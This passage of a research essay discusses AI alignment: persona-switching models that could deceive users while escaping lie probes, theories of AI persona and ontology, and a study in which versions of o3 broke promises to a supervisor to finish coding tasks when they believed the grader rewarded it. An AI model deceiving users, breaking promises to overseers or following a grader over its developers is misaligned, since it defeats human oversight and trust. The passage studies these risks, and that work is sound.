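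A router that switches a model between personas could be especially hard to detect. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so a probe for lying might find nothing, even though the system as a whole is deceiving the user.

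One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a task the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The trained model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own lines. That could mean the whole model has goals, or just that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

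Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their theory. But when a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute the error to its limited ability to play the character. They may well be right, but the theory is hard to refute if every oddity gets this explanation. A better test is to look for stable goals when the model isn't playing a character. Without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 answered a request for a poem about cats with computer code, much as a base model might. If models pursued consistent goals in such cases, the shoggoth view would become much more plausible.

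### Human concepts in an unfamiliar model of the world

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that human concepts exist somewhere inside the AI. A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A person's ontology includes companies, promises and other people. Ontology identification is the problem of finding where, if anywhere, an AI's model of the world represents such concepts.

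An AI's motives would be much easier to read if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. The hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop, is that the structure of the world favours certain high-level concepts, so very different minds will tend to discover the same ones. Wentworth has also considered an extreme case in which the hypothesis is false and a system predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. It could predict every word people say about a company without ever using the concept of a company. The simulation gives better predictions than human concepts would, so training doesn't favour using those concepts.

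Someone objected that if the system can always tell what people would call a company, it doesn't matter whether it has the concept. Wentworth replied that the system's goal is also expressed in its own concepts. If its owners ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long thought, its ideas of what counts as the company and what counts as accepting may be quite different from theirs.

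Another participant illustrated the problem with a system trained to match a philosopher's judgements. The system might learn to predict what the philosopher thinks, the sound waves in one part of his room, or the contents of a computer memory that stores his books. All three would give the right answers in training, but the sound waves would stop tracking his views if he left the room, and the memory would stop tracking them if someone cleared it. As with the networks that had nearly the same outputs but different internals, good performance doesn't show which of the three the system learned.

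The objector thought this sounded like an ordinary failure to generalise, and suggested that someone could always be present to check. That would help if it were practical, but developers want to use AI systems where nobody can check every decision. It's also difficult to test how a system behaves unobserved, because the test is itself a form of observation.

Nothing like the quantum simulator exists, and existing networks give the hypothesis some support. AlphaZero learned about threats and checkmate without seeing a human game, and volunteers could interpret nearly all of the dimensions that vision networks most often share. The hypothesis would be less plausible if capable systems trained on different kinds of data learned high-level concepts that couldn't be translated into one another. Wentworth's warning would be much weaker if researchers found a system with a truly foreign ontology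 and still located a human concept in it that held up in new situations.

### Reinforcement learning after human text

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This could give a model motives it didn't get from human text.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model comes to follow the grader's preferences instead of its developers' or users'. The model's behaviour usually can't reveal this, because the grader mostly rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who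 insist on honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Neither set showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

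| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version had broken promises about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to do so. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that honesty earned the reward.

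Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral significance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, using the gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses, say, single quotation marks when the grader prefers them and the other party prefers double ones, and p₂ is how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap (p₁ − p₂) means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other party's. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the three other parties grew between the early and late versions of the model. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

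Naming two opposed parties matters because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method nearly always identified the right party, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The method also detected a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests when other researchers trained it. On one choice of coding style, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

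The late version of o3 clearly had a usable concept of honesty, since it kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned the reward. An inspector who saw it only in those cases could easily have concluded that it cared about honesty. This is good evidence against inferring human motives from human concepts, at least for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning and no safety training.

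The documents described graders, leaders and honesty in ordinary English, and they changed what the model did, so its concepts must have matched the human ones reasonably well. The result is therefore not evidence that the model had lost its human concepts, and Højmark and colleagues read it the same way. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's representations until human text no longer describes them well, but they didn't examine the internal activity of these versions of o3 to see whether that had begun.

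Reward-seeking may also be readable. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who used probes to find that Claude Fable 5 represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. When the researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So inspectors might be able to find a motive that reinforcement learning strengthened, if they know to look for it.

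The persona selection model can also account for these results, because a student who writes whatever the examiner wants is a familiar character. Researchers could test this explanation by finding the direction in the late model's activity that best tracks its deference to the grader, then checking whether that direction is already active when the base model processes stories about people who flatter examiners. If it is, reinforcement learning probably strengthened an existing character, but if the base model has nothing like it, the training probably created something new.

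Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased training of this kind, but they are unsure whether it will remain as useful. A reader of *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such training eventually uses more computation than learning to predict text.

Højmark and colleagues studied only one reinforcement-learning run, mostly with short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the targeted beliefs. Their conclusion would be weaker if the grader's influence didn't grow in other companies' training runs. It would also matter less in practice if ordinary safety training made models keep their promises even when they believed the grader rewarded breaking them.
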